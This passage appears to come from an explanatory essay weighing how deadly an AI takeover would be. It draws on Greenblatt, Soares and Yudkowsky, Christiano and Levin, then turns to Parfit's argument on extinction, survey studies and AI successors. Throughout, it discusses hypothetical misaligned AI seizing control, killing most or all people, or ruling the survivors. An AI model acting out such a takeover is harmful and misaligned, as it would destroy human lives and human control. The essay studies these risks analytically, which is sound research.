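An AI might also never get round to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on minor priorities that take few resources but are unrelated to their main work, and an AI might be too. Greenblatt finds this plausible but unlikely.

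Some of his readers objected to the idea of a small motive. One gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might mildly prefer a universe with humans in it but still choose something else every time it decided what to do with the Earth. A billionth of the 4 billion galaxies mentioned earlier is four galaxies, which is a lot to give up for a mild preference.

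Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI spends a small *share* of its resources, however rich it becomes. He thinks people care this way, since even someone who wanted to do as much good as possible with the universe would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader accepted that people behave like this but saw little reason to expect it from an AI trained by being rewarded for results.

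The objection is good. The argument shows how little an AI would give up by sparing humanity, but not that the AI would judge the loss as a share of its total resources. The human examples are weak evidence about a mind that developed in a very different way.

### The case that an indifferent AI would kill everyone

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect a superintelligent AI to kill everyone, and in *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares explains why this wouldn't require hatred. An AI could use the energy in living things. If it surrounded the Sun with machines to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another that could become a rival, so leaving them alone would be a risk. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us, "we tend to die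 as a side effect".

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), disputes the argument that a superintelligence would spare Earth because doing so would take so few of its resources. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, would be $77. Arnault can easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he won't do so unless he wants to.

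Greenblatt could accept every step of this argument. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought the Solar System's size alone would protect humans from an AI that didn't care about them. He and Greenblatt roughly agree on the share of resources the AI would give up by sparing humanity, since 4.5 parts in 10 billion is about half a billionth, but they disagree about whether it would want to give that up.

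Soares and Yudkowsky think an AI almost certainly wouldn't care about humans in a way that helped them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant for the sake of argument that an AI might pick up millions of small preferences, including one for free people getting what they want. But they expect its other preferences to distort that one. Humans who want to preserve nature might still get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise change them into something it liked better. It might also count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that far outnumber people.

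They offer these to show how many ways an AI could care slightly about humanity, not as predictions. Only a few leave people alive and free, so they call the right kind of caring a narrow target. Soares has written that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

This is a stronger argument against a good life under AI than against survival. An AI that kept people in a dull enclosure, or enforced the moral views of the 2020s forever, would fail to give them a good life but wouldn't kill them. Some of the other examples, such as editing humans, count as death under Greenblatt's definition, and so would many forced uploads. Soares also expects most schemes for selling humans to aliens to begin with a step most people would call death. The two sides may therefore be imagining some of the same futures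 and classifying them differently.

That can explain only part of the gap. One reader of Redwood Research's version of the notes accepted Greenblatt's framework but gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would have any of the motives he lists. The reader put caring that came from training at about 1 percent, trade with humans in other branches of the universe at 1 percent, and dealings with aliens at 5 to 10 percent. If everyone dies whenever the AI has none of these motives, the chance of extinction rises from 25 percent to at least 85 percent.

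No experiment can yet show how many people an AI takeover would kill. Today's AI systems often act as if they care about people, but Soares and Yudkowsky argue that this is poor evidence of how a far more capable system would act with far more options. It seems unjustified to be certain that humanity would survive a takeover, or to believe that extinction would follow almost automatically.

### Could people survive by being useful?

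An AI might also keep people alive because it needed them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast difference in power are "not enough to guarantee catastrophe". The paper considers a series of cases in which humanity's position gets weaker. At first, people can punish the AI. Then the AI is too strong to punish but must compete with rivals for what humans produce, and after that it has no rivals. In the bleakest case, the AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future.

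Soares and Yudkowsky expect that last case. Horses were useful until cars replaced them, and then their numbers collapsed. Yudkowsky adds that comparative advantage, the economic law that explains how a weaker country can still gain by trading with a stronger one, doesn't guarantee that workers will produce enough to cover the cost of keeping them alive. A superintelligence might get more from the sunlight that falls on a farm than from anything the farmer could sell it. Being useful could still protect people until the AI had enough robots, but Greenblatt's estimate covers 300 years, and few jobs seem safe from a superintelligence for that long.

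### Few deaths or nearly all?

John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026 with a different objection. He thinks a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone.

One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight back if an AI's factories began to make the planet uninhabitable. Either they would stop the AI in time or it would have to exterminate them to remove the threat. He also argues that societies limit the damage from a disaster until their defences fail, and then suffer far more. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians until it loses.

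Levin compares the range of outcomes to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few crashes are violent enough to kill half the passengers but not the rest. Similarly, he argues, a superintelligence that kept improving would soon pass the level where it could kill only half of humanity. Finally, he doubts that a rogue AI would be as rational as Greenblatt's argument assumes, because when today's systems defy people they often seem confused or deliberately malicious.

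These are reasons to expect fewer half-way outcomes, but they don't rule them out. The crash comparison is limited because people are spread over a planet and wouldn't all hit the ground together, as passengers do. The survivors of the German occupation of the Netherlands are a counterexample to the claim about defeated armies. Levin's point about resistance is harder to answer, because Greenblatt's account requires an AI that cares enough to spare some people but not enough to prevent billions of deaths, and that can ignore everyone who tries to stop it.

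Levin's probabilities cover futures with and without a takeover:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, or a tiny fraction survive in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Between 1 and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% die | 63% |

If AI takes over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die. He doesn't show the calculation, but the number fits if the first two rows are the takeovers and half of humanity dies on average in the second, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 89 percent. On that reading, 78 percent of takeovers would end in the first row and none would end with few deaths. Whether few people or nearly everyone died would then depend mostly on whether AI took over.

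Levin's first row also groups extinction with outcomes in which some people survive. If the row starts at 99 percent of people dead, it could include futures with as many as 82 million people alive, so his chance of strict extinction could be well below 29 percent.

Greenblatt's 50 percent and Levin's 89 percent are both expected shares of people killed, and such a figure reveals little about extinction by itself. Two invented forecasters, Dana and Emil, agree that half of humanity would die on average after a takeover:

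| Result of a takeover | Dana | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 10% | 48% |
| Half of humanity dies | 80% | 4% |
| Everyone dies | 10% | 48% |
| Expected share killed | 50% | 50% |

Both expect about 4.1 billion deaths at today's population, but Emil thinks extinction is almost five times as likely as Dana does. Their shared average of 50 percent only implies that the chance of extinction is at most 50 percent, because a 60 percent chance of extinction would by itself bring the average to 60 percent.

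### Christiano's separate numbers

In 2023 Christiano published a list of estimates for different bad outcomes, because people kept asking for one number but meant different things by it. He defined powerful AI as AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by systems that humans build | 15% |
| – by later systems that AI builds | 7% |
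| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of a takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano's estimate of the chance that a takeover kills most people is less than a quarter of the 46 percent figure. Someone who heard only "46 percent" might mistake it for the chance that AI kills everyone. The list also helps explain why his podcast estimates for "doom" and for a deadly takeover differed so much.

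Dividing Christiano's 11 percent chance of a takeover that kills most people by his 22 percent chance of any takeover suggests that about half of takeovers would kill most people. This is approximate because the 11 percent only includes deaths within ten years, and some takeovers could come later. The result is close to Greenblatt's view, but both men rely on much the same argument about how little an AI would give up by sparing people, so their agreement adds little evidence. Christiano also warns that his numbers are best guesses, and that he might say 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 percent another.

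He gives no separate figure for extinction. His 46 percent total is the sum of 22 percent for takeover, 15 percent for other lasting mistakes such as a permanent dystopia, and 9 percent for mass death without a takeover. He calls the 9 percent "extinction" in that sum, although the list defines it as the death of *most* humans. A war that killed 60 percent of people would meet that definition, and the survivors might rebuild.

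## Is killing everyone far worse than killing almost everyone?

Calling the death of most humans "extinction" is a small mistake if all deaths count equally, but a serious one if the last deaths also cost humanity its future. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that they would. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people.
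3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

At today's population, a war that killed 99 percent of people would cause about 8.1 billion deaths and leave 82 million people alive, roughly as many as live in Germany. Parfit predicted that most people would see a greater difference between peace and 99 percent dead than between 99 and 100 percent dead. He thought the second difference was far greater, although it accounts for only a hundredth of the deaths.

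His reason was that extinction would prevent nearly all of the history humans could have. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth could stay habitable for about another billion years. If 82 million people survived, they could rebuild and human history would continue.

The argument needs three premises:

1. If humanity survives, the future will probably contain a very large number of good lives.
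2. The survivors of a war that killed 99 percent of people would probably recover, so most of those future people would still come to exist.
3. It is a great loss if those people never exist.

### How the premises combine

Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with a billion people alive at any time, each living for 100 years. That makes 100 billion future lives. Suppose also that the survivors have an 80 percent chance of recovering, and that a good life that never happens is as great a loss as a death.

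The war that kills 99 percent of people then causes 8.1 billion deaths directly. It also has a 20 percent chance of ending human history anyway, which adds an expected loss of 20 billion future lives. Killing the last 82 million people as well removes the other 80 billion future lives. The gap between killing 99 percent of people and killing everyone is therefore almost three times the gap between killing no one and killing 99 percent.

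Other assumptions give other answers. Let P be the present population, N the number of future lives, r the chance of recovery, and w the weight of a future life compared with a death:

First gap = 0.99 × P + (1 − r) × N × w

Last gap = 0.01 × P + r × N × w

The table shows both gaps in billions of deaths, or the equivalent in future lives:

| Assumptions | First gap | Last gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion future lives, 80% chance of recovery, full weight | 28.1 | 80.1 |
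| The same, but 10 trillion future lives | 2,008 | 8,000 |
| The same, but 4 billion future lives | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| The same, but a 50% chance of recovery | 58.1 | 50.1 |
| The same, but a future life counts a tenth as much as a death | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| The same, but future lives count for nothing | 8.1 | 0.08 |

Even if each future life is given little weight, a long enough future makes extinction far worse than the death of almost everyone. Bostrom has given 10 million billion lives as a conservative estimate of humanity's potential. With that many lives at stake and an 80 percent chance that survivors would recover, the difference between killing almost everyone and killing everyone is larger than the difference between killing no one and killing almost everyone, even if a future life counts for only two millionths of a death.

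But if the survivors have only an even chance of recovering, the war that kills 99 percent destroys half of the future on average, so the first gap is larger than the second however long that future is.

The chance that survivors never recover also limits how much worse extinction can be. Rendall quotes an estimate that a war killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than one killing 99 percent. If the war killing 99 percent had a 20 percent chance of ending human history, the war killing everyone could be at most five times as bad. For it to be a million times as bad, that chance would have to be no more than about one in a million.

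### Do people who never exist lose anything?

A couple who decide not to have a third child don't seem to wrong the child they never have. Philosophers who generalise from such cases hold *person-affecting* views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody who exists at some time. If nobody can be worse off for never existing, the future lives that extinction would prevent count for nothing, as in the last row of the table.

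Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, a theory on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise people. She argues that a contractualist can count only the pain, deaths and trauma. These reasons barely distinguish the two wars in Parfit's example. The war that kills everyone causes about 1 percent more deaths, and perhaps less trauma because it leaves nobody to grieve.

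Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that this conclusion depends on an extra assumption, that people who might never exist can't have a claim to be brought into existence. They argue that contractualism doesn't require this assumption. A contractualist could accept that such claims exist, but would then find it harder to explain why the couple did nothing wrong.

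Views that give no weight to happy future lives also face a problem with unhappy ones. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be pure misery, even if they see no duty to create a happy child. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the *asymmetry*. Any long future will include some miserable lives, and if happy lives can't count in its favour, extinction looks like an improvement. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that the asymmetry doesn't support anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children. But any explanation of why must give happy lives some role, even if only to offset unhappy ones.

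*On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) discusses another problem, raised by the philosopher John Broome. Suppose adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, and no exact amount of harm would balance the addition. A war that killed many people but led to a large baby boom might then be neither better nor worse than peace, even though the deaths are bad and the births are only neutral. Broome calls neutrality that absorbs harm in this way "greedy". This is a serious problem for one way of defending the couple, though there are other ways.

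A person who can't settle the question might give future lives a reduced weight. With the invented figures, the last gap is larger as long as a future life counts for more than about 13 percent of a death. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance that future lives count fully, and an 80 percent chance that they count for nothing, would give them a weight of 20 percent, which is above that threshold. However, philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to average moral theories in this way, and the method tends to favour whichever theory involves the largest numbers.

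### Would the future be long and good?

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people who think the risk of extinction is high should expect a short future, which makes survival now less valuable. If humanity faced a constant 1 percent risk each century, it would survive another 99 centuries on average, close to the 10,000 years in the example. With a 20 percent risk, it would survive only four more centuries on average. At a billion people per century, that would be 4 billion lives, and the first gap would be larger.

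In the example, the two gaps are equal at a risk of about 7 percent per century. A larger population would raise that figure, and a slow recovery would lower it because the survivors might face another disaster before rebuilding.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. In his simplest model, removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one ordinary century, whether the risk was 1 percent or 20 percent. Removing a larger risk is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter.

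One reply is that humanity is passing through a *time of perils*, in which new technologies have made the risk unusually high, but that later generations will lower it and keep it low. If the risk fell to 0.1 percent per century, people who survived the dangerous period could expect about a thousand more centuries. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good grounds for expecting such a large and lasting fall. But someone who gives it even a 10 percent chance can expect about a hundred more centuries on average, which is enough to support Parfit's conclusion in the example. The objection that the future may be short is therefore stronger against claims of astronomical value than against Parfit's ranking.

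The argument also assumes that future lives would be good. If they contained more suffering than happiness on average, their loss would count in favour of extinction. Suppose the future has a 70 percent chance of being good and a 30 percent chance of being equally bad. The expected loss from extinction would then be 40 billion good lives rather than 100 billion, and the last gap would still be about twice the first. If the chance of a good future fell below about 57 percent, the first gap would be larger than the last.

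Some philosophers would reject this kind of averaging. Mogensen draws on his separate paper about whether happiness could ever outweigh the worst suffering. If it couldn't, a future with billions of happy people and a few in extreme agony might be bad overall, and making it longer would probably make it worse. That conclusion is disturbing, but the opposite view means accepting that enough happiness for some can make up for torture for others.

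The philosopher Toby Handfield expects that impartial reasons to keep humanity going will eventually reverse and favour hastening its end. This wouldn't count against Parfit if the reversal were far enough away. A person could think that humanity should one day end itself and still think that a war that ended it now would be a terrible loss.

### Would the survivors recover?

Luisa Rodriguez has studied what would happen after a collapse of civilisation, and found better prospects of recovery than many people expect (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). Disasters tend to affect some regions much less than others, so people would probably survive somewhere. As few as 300 survivors might be able to restore the population.

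At a growth rate of 1 percent a year, 82 million survivors would take about 250 years to reach a billion, and 300 survivors about 1,500 years. Both periods are short compared with the future in the example, though a group of 300 might grow more slowly at first or die out.

The Metaculus forecasters were less optimistic, giving a 22 to 29 percent chance that humans would die out if the population fell below 400 million. A war that killed 99 percent of people would leave far fewer survivors than that, but the forecast covers every possible cause and may be too high for a nuclear war.

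Humanity could also avoid extinction and still never recover. Rodriguez's written summary covers the chance that a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, but not the chance that technology would stagnate indefinitely. Parfit's argument requires the survivors' descendants to live good lives in large numbers for a long time, which a permanent return to subsistence farming would prevent.

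If the other figures in the example stay the same, the last gap is larger only if the chance of a full recovery is above 54 percent. If the survivors had a 75 percent chance of avoiding extinction and then a 70 percent chance of rebuilding an advanced civilisation, the combined chance would be 53 percent, which is just too low. If their chance of avoiding extinction were 99 percent, the combined chance would be 69 percent. Rodriguez's work supports the more optimistic calculation, but the 70 percent chance of rebuilding is a guess in both.

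A war that kills 99 percent of people is worse if the survivors might not recover, because humanity may then lose its future as well. Extinction remains just as bad. Somebody who accepts Parfit's other premises but doubts that survivors would recover therefore has a strong reason to prevent both this war and one that kills everyone.

### Reasons that don't depend on counting lives

Besides the happiness of future people, Parfit appealed to the sciences, the arts and moral progress. He thought those who care most about these would also see the last gap as the larger one, because extinction would prevent all further achievements. Someone can regret that without believing that each missing person is a loss. This reason still depends on the survivors recovering, since 82 million people struggling to grow food would do little science.

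Frick argues that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake, much as people value a work of art or a natural wonder. Someone who values tigers wants the species to survive but need not want as many tigers as the planet can hold. Similarly, a person could have reason to keep humanity going without any reason to increase its numbers.

A war that left 82 million people alive would preserve humanity in this sense. Killing them too would destroy it, and so would add a special loss that the first 8.1 billion deaths mostly would not, even if the future were fairly short. But Frick's view gives no way to compare that loss with those 8.1 billion deaths. A person might agree that humanity is valuable for its own sake and still think that by far the greater part of the harm is the killing of almost everyone alive.

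The comparison also depends on what "humanity" means. In a later paper, *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns points out that philosophers use the word in many different ways. If what matters is the biological species, a few thousand survivors might preserve it completely. But if what matters is human culture, a war that destroyed most languages, libraries and universities would destroy much of the value even if some people survived.

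Samuel Scheffler starts with what matters to living people. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. He also considers a world like the one in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Infertility would cut no lives short, and the Earth's destruction would kill only people who outlive the reader. Yet Scheffler expects many activities would come to seem pointless. A scientist would have little reason to begin research on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years, and even reading novels or studying history might lose some of its appeal.

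He concludes that much of the meaning in people's lives depends on others living after them, including strangers not yet born. So even someone who thinks that never existing harms nobody has a reason to care about extinction.

Scheffler's argument is stronger for a slow extinction that people see coming. It is less clear how it applies to Parfit's wars, because a sudden war that killed everyone would leave nobody to find life meaningless. Scheffler could answer that a project can fail without anyone knowing, as the cancer research would if the people it was meant to help never existed. The war that killed 99 percent would also end most projects, though survivors could continue some.

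Handfield also thinks the best reasons to delay extinction come from particular attachments and projects, but he means those of the last few generations. These reasons depend on what people happen to care about, so a generation that freely decided to have no children and was content to be the last would have much weaker reasons of this kind to continue.

### What do most people think?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about other people. They changed his example by not stating a cause for the catastrophe. They also had the smaller catastrophe kill 80 percent of people instead of 99 percent, to make recovery more believable. They call this near-extinction, although at today's population it would leave 1.6 billion people alive.

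Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80 percent dead and 100 percent dead. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater. The researchers also tried four other versions:

- In the first, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people.
- Another made 80 or 100 percent of people sterile without killing anyone.
- A third asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction.
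- The last promised that if humanity survived, it would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

Each participant saw only one version. The table shows the share of those asked who thought the last gap was larger:

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras killed | 44% | 35% | – |
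| People made sterile | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Excellent future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The participants were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 students. Parfit was right about most of them, at least when they received no further information. Schubert and colleagues suggest that participants were thinking about the victims and overlooking what would happen later. More people chose the last gap when the victims were zebras, or when people were sterilised rather than killed, which supports that explanation. But the effect of sterilisation among Americans was small enough to have been chance.

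The version that promises an excellent future comes close to testing Parfit's third premise directly, because participants were told to assume a long, good future and a full recovery. About a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans still thought that the first gap was larger. Some of them may believe that people who never exist lose nothing. The majority didn't necessarily accept Parfit's argument about future lives, because participants also read that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture forever, which is a separate reason to think it especially bad.

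The table leaves out people who ranked the three outcomes in some other order. They made up 17 percent of the British participants, 12 percent of the Americans and 34 percent of the students who received no further information. Including them lowers the share of those students who thought the last gap was larger from 37 to 24 percent. With 80 percent dead, the first gap contains four times as many deaths as the last, compared with 99 times in Parfit's example, so his original version might have produced even fewer answers in his favour.

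The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research, considered this study but decided not to have it evaluated. A member of the group worried that describing a perfect future steered participants toward an answer, and that people recruited online probably don't represent the British or American public. The first complaint seems fair if we want to know what people would believe after hearing both sides. But the experiment still shows that many people's answers depend on what they assume about the future.

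People with higher scores on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find the last gap larger. Schubert and colleagues take this as a hint that careful thought leads people towards Parfit's view, but people who do well on such tests may differ from others in many ways. The researchers also surveyed 71 people who all considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Without any prompting, 24 of the 28 asked about the basic version thought the last gap was larger. That view may have led them to work on the problem, or they may have picked it up from others who did.

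The same team ran the British study and its American and student repeats, and no independent group seems to have repeated the comparison. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, but did not ask about the two gaps. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 percent of people said that extinction within about a century would be bad, a fifth to a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 percent said it would be good.

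Coleman and colleagues also asked Americans why extinction would be bad. Respondents most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first two are reasons to think that killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Many people may therefore share Parfit's concerns but think first of the victims when a question describes billions of deaths.

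## Does the moral gap remain if an AI rules the survivors?

Parfit thought killing everyone was far worse than killing 99 percent of people because the survivors could rebuild. Survivors of a nuclear war would be short of food, tools and knowledge, but their descendants could replace them. After an AI takeover, the system that had defeated 8 billion people would still be running, and the survivors would have to defeat it before they could decide their own future.

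People could survive without recovering. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the chance of avoiding extinction from the chance of rebuilding civilisation, and surviving for a fixed period from surviving for good. Under AI rule, both rebuilding and long-term survival might depend on what the AI allowed.

Greaves describes a similar case with human rulers, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and people have about a 1 percent chance of ever overthrowing it. Greaves counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe because it makes far worse futures much more likely. The best future open to humanity is still possible, so a measure based only on that future would show no loss.

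The same 1 percent can be put into the earlier example, in which humanity had 100 billion future lives ahead of it and each counted as much as a death. Suppose for now that future lives count only if humans control their own future. The losses, in billions of deaths or the equivalent in future lives, are then:

| Event | Chance that humans recover their future | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A war kills 99% of people | 80% | 28.1 |
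| AI takes over and kills nobody | 1% | 99.0 |
| AI takes over and kills 99% of people | 1% | 107.1 |
| Everyone dies | 0% | 108.2 |

Killing the last 82 million people adds 80.1 billion to the loss from the war, but only 1.1 billion to the loss from the deadly takeover. Even a takeover that kills nobody is more than 90 percent as bad as extinction.

Giving no value to lives under AI rule is too harsh, though. An AI that let a billion people at a time live good lives for the next 10,000 years would preserve all 100 billion future lives. If it kept only 10 million people at a time, it would preserve 1 percent of them. The answer also depends on how large a future humanity has lost. Someone who thinks humans could have settled other galaxies will see even comfortable survival under AI as an almost total loss.

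The survivors might not know what they had lost. In another of Greaves's cases, people organise a resistance against a world dictatorship without knowing that its AI technology makes it impossible to overthrow. Greaves prefers to say that the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, not when people discover that they can't win.

### Would a different extinction estimate change anyone's decisions?

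In the version of his notes that Redwood Research published, Greenblatt claims that people who raised their estimate of the chance of extinction after an AI takeover from 10 to 90 percent probably shouldn't act very differently, at least "on typical worldviews". Humans would lose power either way, and he thinks the future would probably be much less good as a result. He leaves out cases in which AI systems gain power through deals with humans and largely keep their side of those deals.

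A hypothetical choice shows when he would be right. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100 points, a future in which people survive under AI rule is worth 3, and extinction is worth 0. AI has a 20 percent chance of taking over. In takeovers with survivors, 35 percent of people die on average, as Greenblatt estimates. A funder can pay for one of two projects. Project A lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. Project B doesn't affect that chance but prevents a tenth of the extinctions that takeovers would cause, perhaps by making AI systems care slightly more about people.

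| Expected benefit | If 10% of takeovers cause extinction | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|
| Project A, value of the future | 0.97 points | 1.00 points |
| Project B, value of the future | 0.006 points | 0.054 points |
| Project A, deaths prevented | 34 million | 77 million |
| Project B, deaths prevented | 11 million | 96 million |

A funder who cares only about the long-run future should choose project A whichever estimate is right. A funder who wants to save people now alive should choose A if extinction follows 10 percent of takeovers, but B if it follows 90 percent.

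Greenblatt's claim therefore holds only if most of the value at stake lies in the far future, people under AI rule would keep very little of it, and the best available projects prevent takeovers rather than make them less deadly. Greenblatt notes that measures that don't stop a takeover in the long run could still reduce deaths from failed attempts along the way, so a funder focused on living people may find good projects among these measures.

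The reason for changing the estimate also matters. A person might move from 10 to 90 percent after concluding that AI systems would care nothing for humans. That conclusion would also be a reason to expect a worse AI civilisation, and so to put more effort into preventing a takeover. Greenblatt's claim is more convincing if the person has only learned something about the takeover itself, such as how many people an AI would have to kill to win.

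### When survival still makes a large difference

If terrorists use AI to make a pathogen, or a war with automated weapons kills 99 percent of people, no AI rules the survivors, so Parfit's argument applies as it would to any other war or pandemic. Such disasters make up almost half of Christiano's estimate of the chance that most humans die soon after powerful AI arrives. The argument also applies to a failed takeover, because an AI that killed billions of people and then lost its power supply would leave the survivors free to rebuild.

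Survival under AI rule could also be worth a great deal if people lived well. In a comment on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), Rafael Ruiz distinguishes "easygoing" from "fussy" views of utopia. On an easygoing view, humanity achieves most of the value it can by surviving and having good lives. On a fussy view, the best possible future is so much better than most others that even comfortable futures usually miss nearly all of that value. Someone with the easygoing view could think a pleasant life under AI was far better than extinction and only a little worse than freedom, while someone with the fussy view might see AI rule and extinction as almost equally bad.

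But Greenblatt warns that an AI takeover could also leave survivors in conditions as bad as death or worse.

For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, the number of deaths matters most. A takeover that killed nobody and left people comfortable might do them little harm, while one that killed half of humanity would cause 4.1 billion deaths. On this view, the final step to extinction has no special importance because it accounts for few of the deaths.

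### If humans die out but AI successors live on

Extinction might also be less bad if AI systems with valuable lives replaced humans. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* credits Hans Moravec (1988) and Marvin Minsky (1994) with the idea that such a replacement could be desirable.

A more recent essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, compares extinction from AI with extinction from an asteroid. An asteroid could leave a universe without any complex life, but AI systems that replaced humans would probably build a civilisation of their own. The essay evaluates these outcomes using total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, no matter whose it is. On that view, a happy AI counts as much as an equally happy human, so replacing humans could be neutral or even an improvement.

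This depends on AI systems being conscious, or at least having preferences that matter morally. The essay argues that consciousness is probably not rare, since it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. An AI with a strange goal could also be conscious and might get real satisfaction from making paperclips, much as a person does from owning a luxury watch. The essay also argues that humans probably wouldn't fill the universe with happy beings if they stayed in control, because few people want to create new lives for their own sake and many would rather leave nature alone.

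The essay quotes Christiano, who is less optimistic. He thinks comparing AI systems to corporations is as realistic as comparing them to children, and imagines an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

A critic in the discussion under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that nearly all future value will come from beings who deliberately try to create good lives, not from happiness that is a by-product of economic activity. The critic adds that even if humans and AI systems both tried to create good experiences, they might disagree about which were best. By the critic's standards, the AI systems' choices could easily be a hundred times less valuable for the same computing power. The essay's defender replies that happiness counts just as much when someone creates it for selfish reasons, and that a huge population of AI systems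 might have more total happiness than a small, rich human population.

Another participant, Rohin, offers a simple model with a million possible sets of values, all expressed in human moral concepts. Humans hold a random selection of them, and so do the AI systems, but the human selection is certain to include Rohin's. If each selection contained 1,000 sets, there would be only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI systems' selection included Rohin's too. The model gives people a reason to prefer human control even if they know nothing about what the AI systems would want. But AI systems learn from human writing, so their values might overlap with ours more than a random selection would, and values needn't match exactly to produce good lives.

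Greaves's analysis makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. For Greaves, replacement by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the new beings are also intelligent and sentient, meaning that they have experiences that can go well or badly for them. In Greaves's preferred definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future:

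V(before) − V(after) > α × (V(before) − V(extinction))

V is expected value, α is the fraction that counts as large, and V(extinction) is the value if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. "Humanity" here means intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, so V(extinction) describes a future without AI successors of that kind. Greaves says α might be 90 percent, but that 50 percent would also be reasonable.

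Suppose humanity's expected future is worth 100 points, extinction without successors is worth zero, and an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than a share α of that expected value. If α is 90 percent, an AI takeover that kills every human is an existential catastrophe only if the successors' future is worth less than 10 points. If α is 50 percent, the cutoff is 50 points.

| View of the successors' future | Expected value | Existential catastrophe if α is 90%? | If α is 50%? |
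|---|---|---|---|
| As good as humanity's future | 100 | no | no |
| 30% chance that it is as good, otherwise worthless | 30 | no | yes |
| A hundred times less valuable | 1 | yes | yes |

Two people could agree that these successors would be worth 30 points and still disagree about whether the outcome counts as a "catastrophe", if they set α differently. If one person expected 100 points and the other expected 1, they would disagree about the future itself.

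Others would reject Greaves's broad meaning of "humanity". A person who wants the human species to survive for its own sake gives the successors' future no weight, however happy they are. The essay acknowledges this view but describes it as uncompelling. By contrast, according to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord means humanity's potential to include that of its descendants, not only *Homo sapiens*. Sauchelli raises the possibility that some AI systems could count as "us", in which case a future where only they survived might not be our extinction.

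On a view centred on people now alive, even valuable successors would not make up for the deaths of 8.2 billion people. Happy successors can make the loss of humanity's future less bad, but only for people who care about that loss because it reduces the amount of value in the universe, rather than because they care about particular people or the human species.

### Why do some longtermists talk less about extinction?

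Hutchinson started the forum debate in May 2026 with the impression that longtermists had become much less focused on extinction over the previous few years. Many now seemed more worried about a small group of humans using AI to seize power. Hutchinson found this puzzling because preventing extinction seems to change the future indefinitely, while the effects of most actions fade.

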